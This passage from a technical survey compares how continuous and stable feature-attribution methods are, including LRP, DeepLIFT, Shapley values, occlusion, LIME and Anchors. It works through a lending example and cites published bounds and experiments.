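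The result is continuous because RevealCancel also assigns credit through the inactive neuron, which is B at P and A at Q. If the rule skipped inactive neurons, the scores would be (0.76, 0.25) at P and (0.25, 0.76) at Q.

Shrikumar and colleagues warn that a neuron that stays inactive may have received only noise, which RevealCancel can still pass on, while Rescale gives it zero. In their experiments with simulated DNA sequences, scores were less noisy when they used RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers, though the convolutional layers then keep Rescale's jumps.

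In the same experiments, the networks had to detect short patterns called motifs, which some sequences matched better than others. With gradient times input, importance jumped once the match reached a certain strength, then differed little among stronger matches. It rose more gradually with DeepLIFT.

RevealCancel is not continuous in every network. Take ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2) + x3 − x4) near the input (1, 1, 2, 1), where the output is 1. The score of x1 is about 0.38 when x1 is just above x2 and 0.31 when it is just below. The score jumps because the outer neuron has different multipliers for positive and negative input, and the rule counts both parts of the inner neuron as positive input when that neuron is active, but half of each part as positive and half as negative when it is inactive.

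### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation computes the gradient as usual, with a zero signal at inactive ReLUs, but also sets the signal to zero at any ReLU where it is negative. The extra step doesn't change the gradient on either network for the test function, so the scores jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

A third network computes the maximum as ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(m), where m = x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1) is the smaller feature. The signal that reaches ReLU(m) is −1, so guided backpropagation discards it, and the scores are (1, 1) for all positive inputs. This removes the jump, but the scores no longer show which income determines the output.

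Running the rules on the first two networks separates three properties that researchers often want together:

| Rule | P, larger network | P, smaller network | Complete | Continuous here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | (1.01, 0) | (1.01, 0) | yes | no |
| z-plus | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.01, 1.00) | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1.01, 0) | (1.01, 0) | yes | no |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.51, 0.50) | yes | yes |
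| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | no | no |

### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the later layers

An attribution map can also be continuous because the method discards information in the trained network. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) replaced the weights of the later layers with random numbers and tested whether the heatmaps changed. Those layers determine which class the network predicts, so a faithful heatmap should change. Heatmaps from the z-plus rule, guided backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed, while DeepLIFT's did.

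For the z-plus rule, they explain this with a theorem about matrices. Each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix of nonnegative shares. After many layers, the relevances usually point in nearly the same direction, whatever their starting values. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. Starting with all the relevance on the first neuron gives (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, and starting with it all on the second gives (0.4, 0.6). After five layers, both are within 0.0002 of (0.5, 0.5).

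Sixt and colleagues tested whether different random relevances in the final layer led to results with the same direction near the input, using 200 images for each of three networks. For every method except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, the median cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) generally reached at least 0.99, though an LRP variant with large negative shares converged less on VGG-16. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the z-plus heatmaps for the two classes were almost identical.

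This gives a less flattering explanation for the smooth curves that Montavon and colleagues got from a sliding digit. If the later layers can only rescale a heatmap, kinks in those layers can't rearrange it. Sixt and colleagues did not measure continuity, so this explanation is an inference. It also matters less in shallow networks, since the two-layer calculation at P does depend on the final weights. RevealCancel also gives the continuous answer while keeping negative contributions, so continuity doesn't require discarding them.

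DeepLIFT appears to pass the test because its rule for weighted sums lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT's heatmaps converged too.

One response is to use the basic rule in the last, fully connected layers and a rule closer to z-plus in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this made the heatmaps respond to changes in the later layers, but mostly by changing the intensity of different areas while the fine detail stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the problem remained. The combination also brings back the basic rule's jumps in the layers where it restores sensitivity. Another proposal subtracts the heatmap for the other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. Sixt and colleagues found that this makes the difference between classes visible but doesn't fix the underlying convergence.

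They also accept that the problem is harmless in some applications. Detecting Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan may depend mainly on local, low-level features, and the disease affects the whole brain, so the later layers have little conflicting evidence to resolve.

### Bounds on relevance values

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, offer a more favourable explanation of the same insensitivity. They study LRP-β, which multiplies the shares of positive contributions by 1 + β and subtracts β times the shares of negative ones. With β = 0 it is the z-plus rule, and each score is then between 0 and 1 as a fraction of the starting relevance. For larger β, the range of a score in a network with n layers is at most

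2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹

This bound doesn't include the size of the weights, whereas the corresponding bound for the gradient includes the product of all layers' weight norms. Binder and colleagues argue that this explains why randomising the weights changes LRP attributions so little.

The bound limits the size of the relevance scores, but Sixt and colleagues compared their directions, which don't depend on size. So the two explanations are compatible, and the newer one doesn't address the criticism that later layers have too little influence on the heatmap's direction. A bound on size doesn't rule out jumps either, as the gradient of the test function shows. For β = 1 and ten layers, the bound is also very loose, at about 790,000 times the starting relevance.

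Their experiments measure something closer to stability. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they averaged the heatmaps of 25 to 100 altered copies of each image, then repeated this with new copies and compared the two averages. The differences were hundreds to tens of thousands of times larger for the squared gradient than for the z-plus rule. Much of that gap came from the scale of the scores, but the gradient's differences were still about two to five times as large after the averages were rescaled to equal length. LRP's advantage was smaller with β = 1, and on ResNet-50 it disappeared for averages of 25 copies. The alterations included strong noise and changes of colour, so these results describe variation over a wide neighbourhood and can't show whether a map is discontinuous.

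The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* tests faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring parts of an image first. Heatmaps did worse on this test when β was too high or γ too low. A low γ brings LRP close to gradient times input, so for γ, the less stable setting was also less faithful.

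## Occlusion and Shapley values on continuous models

Occlusion and Shapley values remove features from the input and measure how the model's output changes, so unlike LRP and DeepLIFT, they do not need access to the neurons inside a network. If the model is continuous, their scores usually are too, although they can have corners. The main exception is when the removed features are replaced with values that depend on the rest of the input.

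### Removing one feature, or every combination

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so removing a feature means giving it another value, such as its baseline value. Let f(S) be the output when the features in the set S keep their values and the rest take replacement values. Occlusion removes one feature at a time:

score of i = f(all features) − f(all features except i)

With a zero baseline, removing x1 at P lowers the output of the test function from 1.01 to 1.00, and removing x2 doesn't change it. The scores are (0.01, 0) at P and (0, 0.01) at Q.

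The Shapley value starts from the baseline and adds the features one by one. Each feature gets the change in output that occurs when it joins, averaged over every possible order. With two features there are two orders, and at P they give:

| Order | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 1.01 | 0 |
| x2 first | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.50 |

At Q the scores are (0.50, 0.51). For d features, the formula is

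φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In every order the changes add up to f(x) minus the output at the baseline, so Shapley values are complete. Occlusion is not: its scores at P add up to only 0.01.

For both methods, the scores change by 0.02 in total between P and Q. The ratio is 1.41, compared with 143 for gradient times input.

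### Why the scores are continuous but have corners

Each occlusion or Shapley score is a weighted sum of the model's outputs on finitely many partly replaced inputs, with fixed weights. A small change in the original input changes each partly replaced input by a small amount or not at all. If the model is continuous, each output changes only slightly, and so does the score.

The corners of the model remain in the occlusion scores and Shapley values. On the test function, the occlusion score of x1 is max(0, x1 − x2), which is flat on one side of the diagonal and rises on the other. The Shapley values equal the z-plus scores on the larger network, which also have a corner on the diagonal.

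Removing an input can also add corners to the scores where the model has none. Near the input (0.5, 2), the test function returns x2. With the baseline (0.5, 0.5), removing x2 leaves max(x1, 0.5), which has a corner at x1 = 0.5, so the score of x2 has one there too. These corners don't occur if the model is differentiable everywhere. With a fixed baseline, the scores have at least as many derivatives as the model, whereas the gradient generally has one fewer.

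A variant of occlusion shows where the gradient's jump comes from. It lowers a feature by a small step, rather than removing it, and divides the change in output by the step. At P, a step of 0.1 gives (0.1, 0), and a step of 0.01 gives (1, 0), which is the gradient. For any fixed step the scores are continuous, but they can change at a rate of up to 1/step. As the step shrinks to zero, this increasingly steep change becomes the jump in the gradient.

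### A bound on the change in scores

Lin and colleagues proved that the scores of removal methods satisfy

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ r · s · ‖x − x′‖₂

where r depends on how the method removes features and s on how it combines the outputs:

| Choice | Factor |
|---|---|
| Fixed replacement values | r = L |
| Marginal averages | r = L |
| Conditional averages | r = L + 2BM |
| Occlusion, Shapley or Banzhaf values | s = 2√d |
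| RISE | s = √d |

L is the model's Lipschitz constant and B is an upper bound on the size of its output. The Banzhaf value resembles the Shapley value but gives every set S the same weight. RISE averages the model's output over all sets that include the feature.

For fixed replacement values, the proof has three steps:

1. Replacing the same features with the same values can't move two inputs further apart, so each f(S) changes by at most L · ‖x − x′‖.
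2. A Shapley, Banzhaf or occlusion score adds outputs with weights that sum to 1 and subtracts others with weights that sum to 1. It therefore changes by at most 2L · ‖x − x′‖.
3. The straight-line distance between two lists of d scores is at most √d times the largest single change.

For the test function, the bound is 2√2, or about 2.83. The true constants are 1.41 for occlusion and 1.14 for Shapley values, so the bound is about 2 and 2.5 times as large, respectively.

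The growth with √d does occur for occlusion. One example is a model that returns the smallest of d positive features. With a zero baseline, removing any feature lowers the output to zero, so every feature's score equals the whole output. Lowering the smallest feature by 0.01 therefore lowers all d scores by 0.01, which moves the vector of scores a Euclidean distance of 0.01 · √d.

For the Banzhaf value, the bound grows with the number of features only because of how it was proved. Lin and colleagues give a second inequality, which uses the combined change in all 2ᵈ outputs. By that inequality, the Banzhaf value is the most stable of the methods that treat features symmetrically and keep each score between the feature's smallest and largest contributions. Combining the inequality with the first step gives a bound of √2 · L for any number of features.

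### Averages that depend on the input

A method can average over several replacement values instead of using a fixed one. A marginal average takes them from the whole dataset. In the lending example, it replaces the second partner's income with those of all second partners on record. A conditional average uses only couples whose first partner earns the same as this couple's first partner. Sarpong and Commey say that the definition of f(S) is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, and that marginal and conditional averages agree only when the features are independent.

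Marginal averages don't weaken the guarantee, because the replacement values come from the same distribution for every input. With conditional averages, that distribution can change with the input, and M limits how fast it may change. If the distribution changes discontinuously, the scores can be discontinuous too.

Suppose that when the first partner earns at most $100,000, the second earns either nothing or $150,000, with equal probability. When the first partner earns more, the second always earns $150,000. Take a couple who earn $100,000 and $150,000. Their output is 1.5, and removing the second income gives an average output of 1.25, so the second income's occlusion score is 0.25. If the first partner earns one dollar more, the average rises to 1.5 and the score falls to 0, even though the model is continuous.

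For normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues give a formula for M. With two standardised features, M is about 0.6 at a correlation of 0.5, 1.5 at 0.9 and 5 at 0.99. At a correlation of 1, M is infinite, although the scores in their experiments still changed at a limited rate. They attribute this mismatch to a loose inequality in the derivation of M, but no finite M exists in this case. The known feature determines the removed one exactly, so any change in the known feature makes the conditional distributions before and after the change completely different. The mismatch arises because the measure of difference between distributions does not account for how far the replacement values have moved.

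### A smooth model or a smooth gradient

These guarantees require the model to have a finite Lipschitz constant. Lin and colleagues contrast them with the guarantees for gradient methods, which require the model's gradient to have one. ReLU networks meet the first condition but generally not the second.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, tends to lower both constants because products of the layers' weight norms bound them from above.

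Experiments by Lin and colleagues support this. They trained networks on 4,898 white wines with 11 features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values from all 2,048 subsets of the features. Stronger weight decay made the scores more stable for all three ways of removing features, and it did the same on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy changed little on the first three datasets, but strong weight decay could reduce it on the ImageNet classes.

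They also tested the bound on a logistic regression with four features, trained on 500 synthetic examples generated with true weights of 5, 0, 3 and 1. For the true weights, L is 1.48, and Shapley values with a fixed baseline can change at most 5.9 times as much as the input. They randomly changed 50 test inputs by distances of up to 2, and the largest resulting changes in the Shapley values stayed below the theoretical limit. When they multiplied the trained weights by factors from 0.05 to 2, the observed limit grew in proportion. The bound was often much too high, which they name as the main limitation of their results.

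### Small changes to the model

Adding 0.001 · sin(1,000,000 · x1) to the test function changes each output by at most 0.001, or $100 in the lending example. But the slope of the added term varies between −1,000 and 1,000, so near P the gradient score of x1 can be anything from −999 to 1,001, depending on the last digits of x1. The Shapley value of x1 at P stays between 0.509 and 0.511, and x2's doesn't change.

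A second theorem by Lin and colleagues covers such cases. If two models f and f′ never differ by more than ε, their scores at the same input differ by at most s · ε. Here the bound is 2√2 · 0.001, or about 0.003. The removal methods in the table are therefore continuous in the model, so they also satisfy implementation invariance.

The second theorem can also help when the first gives a weak bound. The sine term raises L to about 1,001, so the first theorem allows the scores to change about 2,800 times as fast as the input. But by the second theorem, they never differ by more than 0.003 from the original scores, which change slowly, so any fast changes are tiny.

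*Accumulated local effects*, a way of plotting a feature's effect across a dataset, have a weaker guarantee because they add up slopes. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) bounds how much they change from one model to another by the difference between the models' partial derivatives. For partial dependence plots, which average outputs, the bound is the difference between the models' outputs. In the sine example, the partial derivatives differ by 1,000 and the outputs by 0.001.

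With fixed values or marginal averages, the two models must also agree on inputs that never occur in practice. A lender whose applicants always have two incomes could exploit this by making the model return 0 when the second income is zero. If the output fell continuously to 0 below the lowest income on record, no real applicant's score would change, but the Shapley values at P would become (0.005, 1.005), hiding the role of the first income.

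Conditional averages resist this manipulation because they use only realistic inputs. Lin and colleagues compared logistic regressions with weights (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1) on data where the first two features were always equal, so the two models make the same predictions. With a zero baseline, the first model's Shapley values at (1, 1, 0, 0) are 0.49 for x1 and 0 for x2, and the second model's are the reverse. With conditional averages, the two models' Shapley values were nearly the same. However, these values split the credit equally between the two features, even though each model ignores one of them.

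They also replaced the trained weights of the wine network with random ones, starting from the output layer. Once all the weights were random, the correlation between the old and new scores was near zero for removal methods but about 0.5 for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The result is useful, but it doesn't follow from the second theorem, which limits how much scores can change but doesn't require them to change.

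### Which scores continuity in the model allows

Taimeskhanov and Garreau start from the opposite direction and ask what continuity in the model implies about a method. They also assume linearity, which means that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their scores. For continuous models with inputs between 0 and 1, a classical theorem then implies that every score has the form

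φᵢ(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμ(y)

Each score is a weighted sum of the model's outputs. The weights μ can be negative and can depend on the input and the feature, but not on the model, and their total absolute value is finite. For the Shapley value of x1 with two features and a zero baseline, the weights are +1/2 at (x1, x2) and (x1, 0), and −1/2 at (0, x2) and (0, 0). No such weights produce the gradient, because approximating it requires weights of +1/t at the input and −1/t at a point a distance t away, which grow without limit as t shrinks.

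The theorem doesn't imply that attributions are continuous in the input. Winner takes all has the required form, since it gives the larger feature a weight of +1 at the input and −1 at the baseline, and gives the other feature no weights. These weights switch features at the diagonal, so the attributions can jump there.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose designing methods by choosing the weights directly. In their two-feature example, the score of x1 is the average of f(x1, y) over all y from 0 to 1. For the test function this is (1 + x1²)/2, which has no corner because averaging over y smooths it out. But the scores are not complete, and a feature the model ignores can still receive credit. For example, if the model returns x2, the score of x1 is 1/2 at every input.

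They accept this because they consider the usual axioms too restrictive. They proved that if a method is linear and complete, gives zero to features that never matter, and has a Lipschitz constant Lₓ with respect to the model, its scores equal

gradient × (input − baseline) + a remainder of at most Lₓ · d · M/2

where M here is the model's largest curvature. For a linear model the remainder is zero. They suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing them, but M then grows without limit as the smoothing decreases. For the softplus version of the test function with β = 100, M is 50 and the bound for Shapley values is about 141, far larger than any of the scores. Shapley values with a zero baseline meet all four conditions, yet at P they give (0.51, 0.50) where gradient times input gives (1.01, 0). The theorem is therefore informative about nearly linear models but not about behaviour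 near a kink.

### Estimates from random samples

Computing exact Shapley values for d features requires evaluating 2ᵈ feature sets, more than a billion for 30 features. Software usually samples sets or orders of features at random, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. At P, a single random order gives x1 a score of either 1.01 or 0.01. The average over 100 random orders has a standard deviation of 0.05, five times the true difference in x1's score between P and Q.

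If the software uses the same random orders for every input, the estimate is a fixed sum of continuous outputs, so it is continuous but can be wrong. This may be why *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* found that SHAP attributions were stable under small input changes but almost unrelated from one run to the next.

Marginal and conditional averages usually require sampling too. Lin and colleagues give a formula for the number of replacement values that guarantees a given accuracy. For outputs between −1 and 1, estimating one f(S) to within 0.01 with 95% probability takes about 74,000 values. They used 250 for the wine data. The formula covers the worst case, so the actual errors were probably much smaller than its bound.

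### Continuous scores that mislead

For a couple who each earn $100,000, occlusion gives both incomes a score of zero because removing either one alone leaves the output at 1. A reader could conclude that neither income matters, but removing both lowers the output to 0. The scores are continuous near this input and correctly measure the effect of removing each income alone, but they don't show that either income can substitute for the other.

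Shapley values give each partner 0.5 here, but they can mislead in other ways. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, study a family of models that includes this one:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), x1 = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever x2 is. Removing features by averaging over their possible values gives f(S) = 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with x1 known, 1.25 with x2 known, and 1 with both known. Adding x1 first raises the output by 0.25, and adding it second lowers the output by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. The Shapley value of x2 is 0.25.

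Létoffé and colleagues then built models with a finite Lipschitz constant that produce the same pattern of averages, and sketched how to make them differentiable any number of times. Making the model smoother therefore doesn't solve the problem. The zero is the correct average of two opposite contributions, but it doesn't mean the feature has no influence.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, blame the definition of f(S) instead of the Shapley formula. They propose replacing the average output with a function based on which sets of features are enough to guarantee the prediction. If that function returns only yes or no for each set, the scores can take only finitely many values, so they would have to jump wherever they change, even on a model with no jumps or corners.

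## LIME, image segments and rule-based explanations

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides parts of the input and records how the output changes, much like occlusion and Shapley values. It then fits a linear model to the results and uses the coefficients as scores. The fit is continuous if the model being explained is continuous. Discontinuities come from the other steps, which decide how the input is divided into parts and which parts appear in the explanation.

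### The linear fit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Describe the input by on/off features, such as the words of a text or the segments of an image. "On" keeps the original part and "off" replaces it, for example with grey.
2. Draw random combinations of on and off, and run the model on each resulting input.
3. Give each sample a weight for its closeness to the original, such as exp(−m/σ²), where m is the number of features that are off.
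4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the on/off features.

With ordinary least squares, the coefficients are

(ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀW y

where Z lists the on/off combinations (with a column of ones for the intercept), W holds the weights and y the model's outputs. If Z and W stay the same when the input moves, each score is a fixed weighted sum of outputs, so it is continuous for the same reason as a Shapley value.

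On the test function, with zero as the replacement value and all four combinations in the sample, the scores at P approach the Shapley values (0.51, 0.50) as σ grows and the occlusion scores (0.01, 0) as σ shrinks. For every σ, the scores change by a total of 0.02 between P and Q, a ratio of 1.41.

### Quartile bins

For tables, the standard software by default divides each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. The on/off feature then indicates whether a sample's value is in the same bin as the input's. To draw a sample, the software picks a random bin for each feature and then a random value inside that bin. It never uses the input's exact values after assigning them to bins.

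Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that as the number of samples grows, the scores converge to values that depend only on which bin each input feature falls into. Apart from sampling noise, the explanation is therefore constant within each box formed by these bins and generally jumps at the borders. With four bins for each of the eleven features in the wine data, there are 4¹¹ boxes, or about 4.2 million.

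For a linear model, they found that a feature's score is its weight times the difference between the mean of the sampled values in the input's bin and the average of the other bins' means. For example, if the model is f(x) = x and the training data is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the bin borders are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the bin means are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. At x = 0.499, the score is 0.375 − (0.125 + 0.625 + 0.875)/3, or about −0.167.

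| x | Bin | LIME score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.251 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.167 | −0.249 |
| 0.499 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.167 | −0.001 |
| 0.501 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.001 |
| 0.749 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.249 |

As x goes from 0.499 to 0.501, the output rises by 0.002, while the LIME score changes sign and moves about 167 times as far. The Shapley value, computed by averaging over the marginal distribution of the removed feature, is x − 0.5. LIME's score is a step function that follows the same line, scaled up by a third.

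The number of bins also affects the scores. With five bins, 0.499 and 0.501 are both in the middle one, and the score there is exactly zero, however large the feature's weight in the model. In an experiment by Garreau and von Luxburg with ten features, going from four bins to five brought every score close to zero for the same model and input. With p bins, the jump at each border in the example is 1/(p − 1), so finer bins make it smaller. But only one sample in p falls into the input's own bin, so finer bins also make the estimate noisier.

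Binning also affects the scores for the test function. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to $200,000, which puts one bin border at $100,000. With the default weights and many samples, the scores are about (0.09, −0.24) at P and (−0.24, 0.09) at Q, a ratio of 47. A couple who earn $102,000 and $101,000 and a couple who earn $149,000 and $101,000 both get about (0.07, 0.07), because all four incomes are in the same bin.

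Like winner takes all, binned LIME is continuous in the model but not in the input. For a fixed input, Garreau and von Luxburg bound the change in the scores between two models by a constant times the largest difference between the models' outputs. The constant is about 5.5 for one feature and the default settings.

LIME bins continuous features because "income between $100,000 and $150,000" is easier to understand than a coefficient per dollar. With binning, however, the samples come from the whole range of the data, so they resemble a global neighbourhood more than a local one, as *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out. Users can turn the binning off. C-LIME, a variant for continuous features, has a finite Lipschitz constant, according to *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021).

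### Segments that move with the pixels

For photographs, the on/off features are usually superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A segmentation algorithm computes them from the image, so changing a pixel can change the features themselves. SLIC, a common choice, assigns each pixel to the group nearest to it in colour and position. A pixel about equally far from two groups can switch between them after a tiny change to the image.

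A strip of three pixels is enough to show the effect. The outer pixels have brightness 0.2 and 0.8, and the middle one joins whichever neighbour is closer in brightness. The model adds up the three values, and "off" means black, so each segment's score is its total brightness:

| Middle pixel | Segments | Scores shown on the three pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | left / middle and right | 0.20, 1.30, 1.30 |
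| 0.499 | left and middle / right | 0.70, 0.70, 0.80 |

Changing a single pixel's value by 0.002 changes all three scores, even though the model is linear. In a real image, the number of segments can change too, and then the old and new scores refer to different lists of features.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how much LIME's rankings depend on the segmentation. Their classifier sorts scanned documents, and earlier research had found that such classifiers often rely on identification codes printed on the page. When the segments followed the blocks of text, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC segments, the code was among the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. The study changed the segmentation algorithm and left the pixels alone, so it shows how far scores can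 move when the segments change, but not how often a small change to an image has that effect.

A fixed grid removes this source of jumps because its borders don't depend on the pixels, but it can cut through the things a reader cares about. Telnoff and colleagues restored segments to a blank page in order of importance and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence returned. A 4 × 4 grid scored 0.589 on this test (higher is better), compared with 0.764 for text blocks and 0.374 for SLIC.

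### Keeping only the top few

Ribeiro and colleagues limit an explanation to K features, arguing that nobody can make sense of hundreds of weights. They choose the features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refit the linear model using only those features.

When two features are nearly tied for the last of the K places, a small change can swap which one is selected. With K = 1 and equal weights on all four combinations, the continuous scores (0.51, 0.50) at P become (0.51, 0), and those at Q become (0, 0.51). The ratio rises from 1.41 to about 72. This is partly because the second fit gives a newly selected feature its full score at once, whereas a Lasso with a fixed penalty normally starts the feature's score near zero and increases it gradually.

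### Differences between runs

LIME's random sampling causes a different kind of instability, in which two runs on the same input give different scores. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) call both kinds "stability" in their survey of LIME variants, *Which LIME should I trust?*, but the two kinds have different remedies. Fixing the random seed makes repeated runs identical but doesn't move the bin borders. Drawing more samples reduces the noise, which makes the jumps at those borders easier to see.

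Tests that repeat the calculation on an unchanged image measure only the noise:

- *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images with the segments held fixed. The agreement between the rankings of the top ten segments averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. A variant that replaces hidden segments with realistic image content did slightly worse, at 0.852.
- Telnoff and colleagues found average rank correlations between runs of 0.432 for Quickshift (LIME's default segmentation algorithm), 0.792 for SLIC and 0.975 for the 4 × 4 grid. More segments generally meant less agreement, because the fit has to estimate more coefficients from the same number of samples.

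Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, concluded that LIME's closeness weights make its scores unstable from run to run, though Ribeiro and colleagues had thought the weights made LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". With 20 segments and the default σ of 0.25, a sample with one segment off has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a typical sample, with half of them off, about 10⁻⁷⁰. With weights this small, the fit's penalty on large coefficients dominates and pushes all the scores towards zero, so their ranking is largely noise. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the lists of the top 20 segments from two runs had an overlap of only about 0.4 (shared segments divided by all segments on either list).

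Their alternative, GLIME, is more likely to draw samples close to the original input. One version keeps each segment on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and gives all samples equal weight. As the number of samples grows, its scores approach the same values as LIME's, and Tan and colleagues report stable results with 200 to 400 samples.

That figure can mislead, because at σ = 0.25 the formula gives each segment about a one in nine million chance of being turned off in each sample. For an image with 40 segments, a few hundred samples would almost certainly all be the original image, so every run would return the same scores and we would learn nothing about the model from them. GLIME also needed fewer samples than LIME at larger σ, and those results are better evidence. However, the image experiments still used Quickshift, so a small change to an image could alter the segments.

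DLIME removes all of LIME's randomness, so two runs on the same input give identical scores. It sorts the training data into clusters and takes its samples from the cluster of the input's nearest neighbours. But when the input moves closer to a neighbour from a different cluster, the whole sample changes at once, so the scores can jump.

Knab and colleagues list 48 variants of LIME, 20 of which aim to improve stability. Of these, 11 leave the feature-generation step unchanged. If that step uses bins or superpixels, the jumps at their borders remain.

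### The 2018 measurements

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made the best-known early measurements of LIME's stability. For each test input, they searched the points within 0.1 of it in every feature for the one with the largest ratio of change in scores to change in input. They ran this search on 100 images, using a network that recognises handwritten digits, for seven methods: LIME, SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP-ε and occlusion. They limited the search to 200 evaluations per image, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower.

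Small changes significantly affected all seven methods, LIME most of all. The researchers attributed LIME's sensitivity to its few, large superpixels, and concluded that methods that perturb the input are more prone to instability than gradient methods.

This can be consistent with the formulas, in which the gradient of a ReLU network jumps and occlusion is continuous. A search over 200 neighbours can miss the large jumps, and a method with no finite Lipschitz constant can then get a lower value than a continuous method that changes steeply. The methods' scores are also on different scales.

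If LIME draws new samples for each input, sampling noise also changes its explanations. Two runs on one image might differ by 0.05 through noise alone. For two images 0.001 apart, that difference gives a ratio of 50 between the change in explanation and the change in input, even if the exact scores are equal. The 2018 values for LIME may therefore combine sampling noise with real changes in the explanation.

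For tabular data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) compared only LIME and SHAP. They used logistic regression on one dataset and random forests on the rest. A random forest's output jumps, so some of the instability on those datasets may have come from the models. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) used simpler models, logistic regression and naive Bayes. LIME again appeared to be the least robust of the three methods tested, although its scores were the most accurate. SHAP had the best local Lipschitz values. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that the borders between LIME's bins may explain the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found.

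### Rules instead of scores

Some methods, by design, produce explanations that cannot change gradually. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces LIME's coefficients with a rule such as "if the credit score is at most 649, the model predicts a bad loan". A rule qualifies as an anchor if the prediction stays the same in at least 95% of random variations that satisfy it. The method searches for the qualifying rule that covers the most cases.

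Continuous features must first be divided into ranges, and the Alan Turing Institute lists the resulting "arbitrary thresholds" among the method's limitations. Finitely many ranges give finitely many rules, so the output can change only in jumps. A heatmap that highlights only the top 10% of pixels, or only those above a cutoff, also changes in jumps, even if the underlying scores are continuous, because each pixel is either highlighted or not.

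Huang and colleagues test explanations on a series of 100 images that gradually turns a circle into a triangle. The explanation must move steadily further from the explanation of the first image, so a map that stays constant for twenty images and then jumps fails within each constant region as well as at the jump.

Both rules can be correct even when an explanation jumps from one to the other. Suppose the lender approves every couple who score above 1.005, and the ranges have a border at that value. The anchor at P is "the first partner earns more than $100,500", and the anchor at Q is the same statement about the second partner. Each rule guarantees approval and holds at only one of the two points, so a correct method has to switch between them.

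The best argument for rules is that people can apply them. In a study with 26 students who knew some machine learning, Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants to predict a model's behaviour on new cases, or to answer "I don't know". These are the results after one explanation:

| Task | Correct with LIME | Correct with anchors | Answered with LIME | Answered with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
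| Income | 68% | 100% | 89% | 43% |
| Reoffending | 98% | 98% | 55% | 25% |
| Questions about image 1 | 58% | 93% | 72% | 32% |
| Questions about image 2 | 76% | 99% | 54% | 27% |

The accuracy figures cover only the cases participants chose to answer, and they answered about half as many with anchors as with LIME. This is partly intended, since a rule, unlike a list of weights, shows where it stops applying. After a second explanation, LIME users were slightly more accurate than anchor users on the income task (90% versus 87%). The new cases were random, so the study is weak evidence about how people use a rule for a case close to its border.

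### What to report near a border

Anchors get longer near the model's decision boundary, which warns the reader that the prediction is easily reversed. In one example, the model put the probability that a man earned over $50,000 at 0.57, and almost any change to his details reversed the prediction. The anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, education and country. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that such a rule shows little except that the boundary is close, and that LIME may be the better choice there.

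A bin border gives no such warning, because it may be far from any decision boundary. At x = 0.499, tabular LIME returns a score of −0.167 for "x between 0.25 and 0.5". The label shows that the border is close, but not that the score changes sign on the other side. Someone whose measurement is accurate to 0.01 needs both scores and the position of the border. Similarly, a list of the top five features would be less misleading if it included the sixth whenever the fifth and sixth are nearly tied. A superpixel heatmap could be shown with a second heatmap from a slightly different segmentation.

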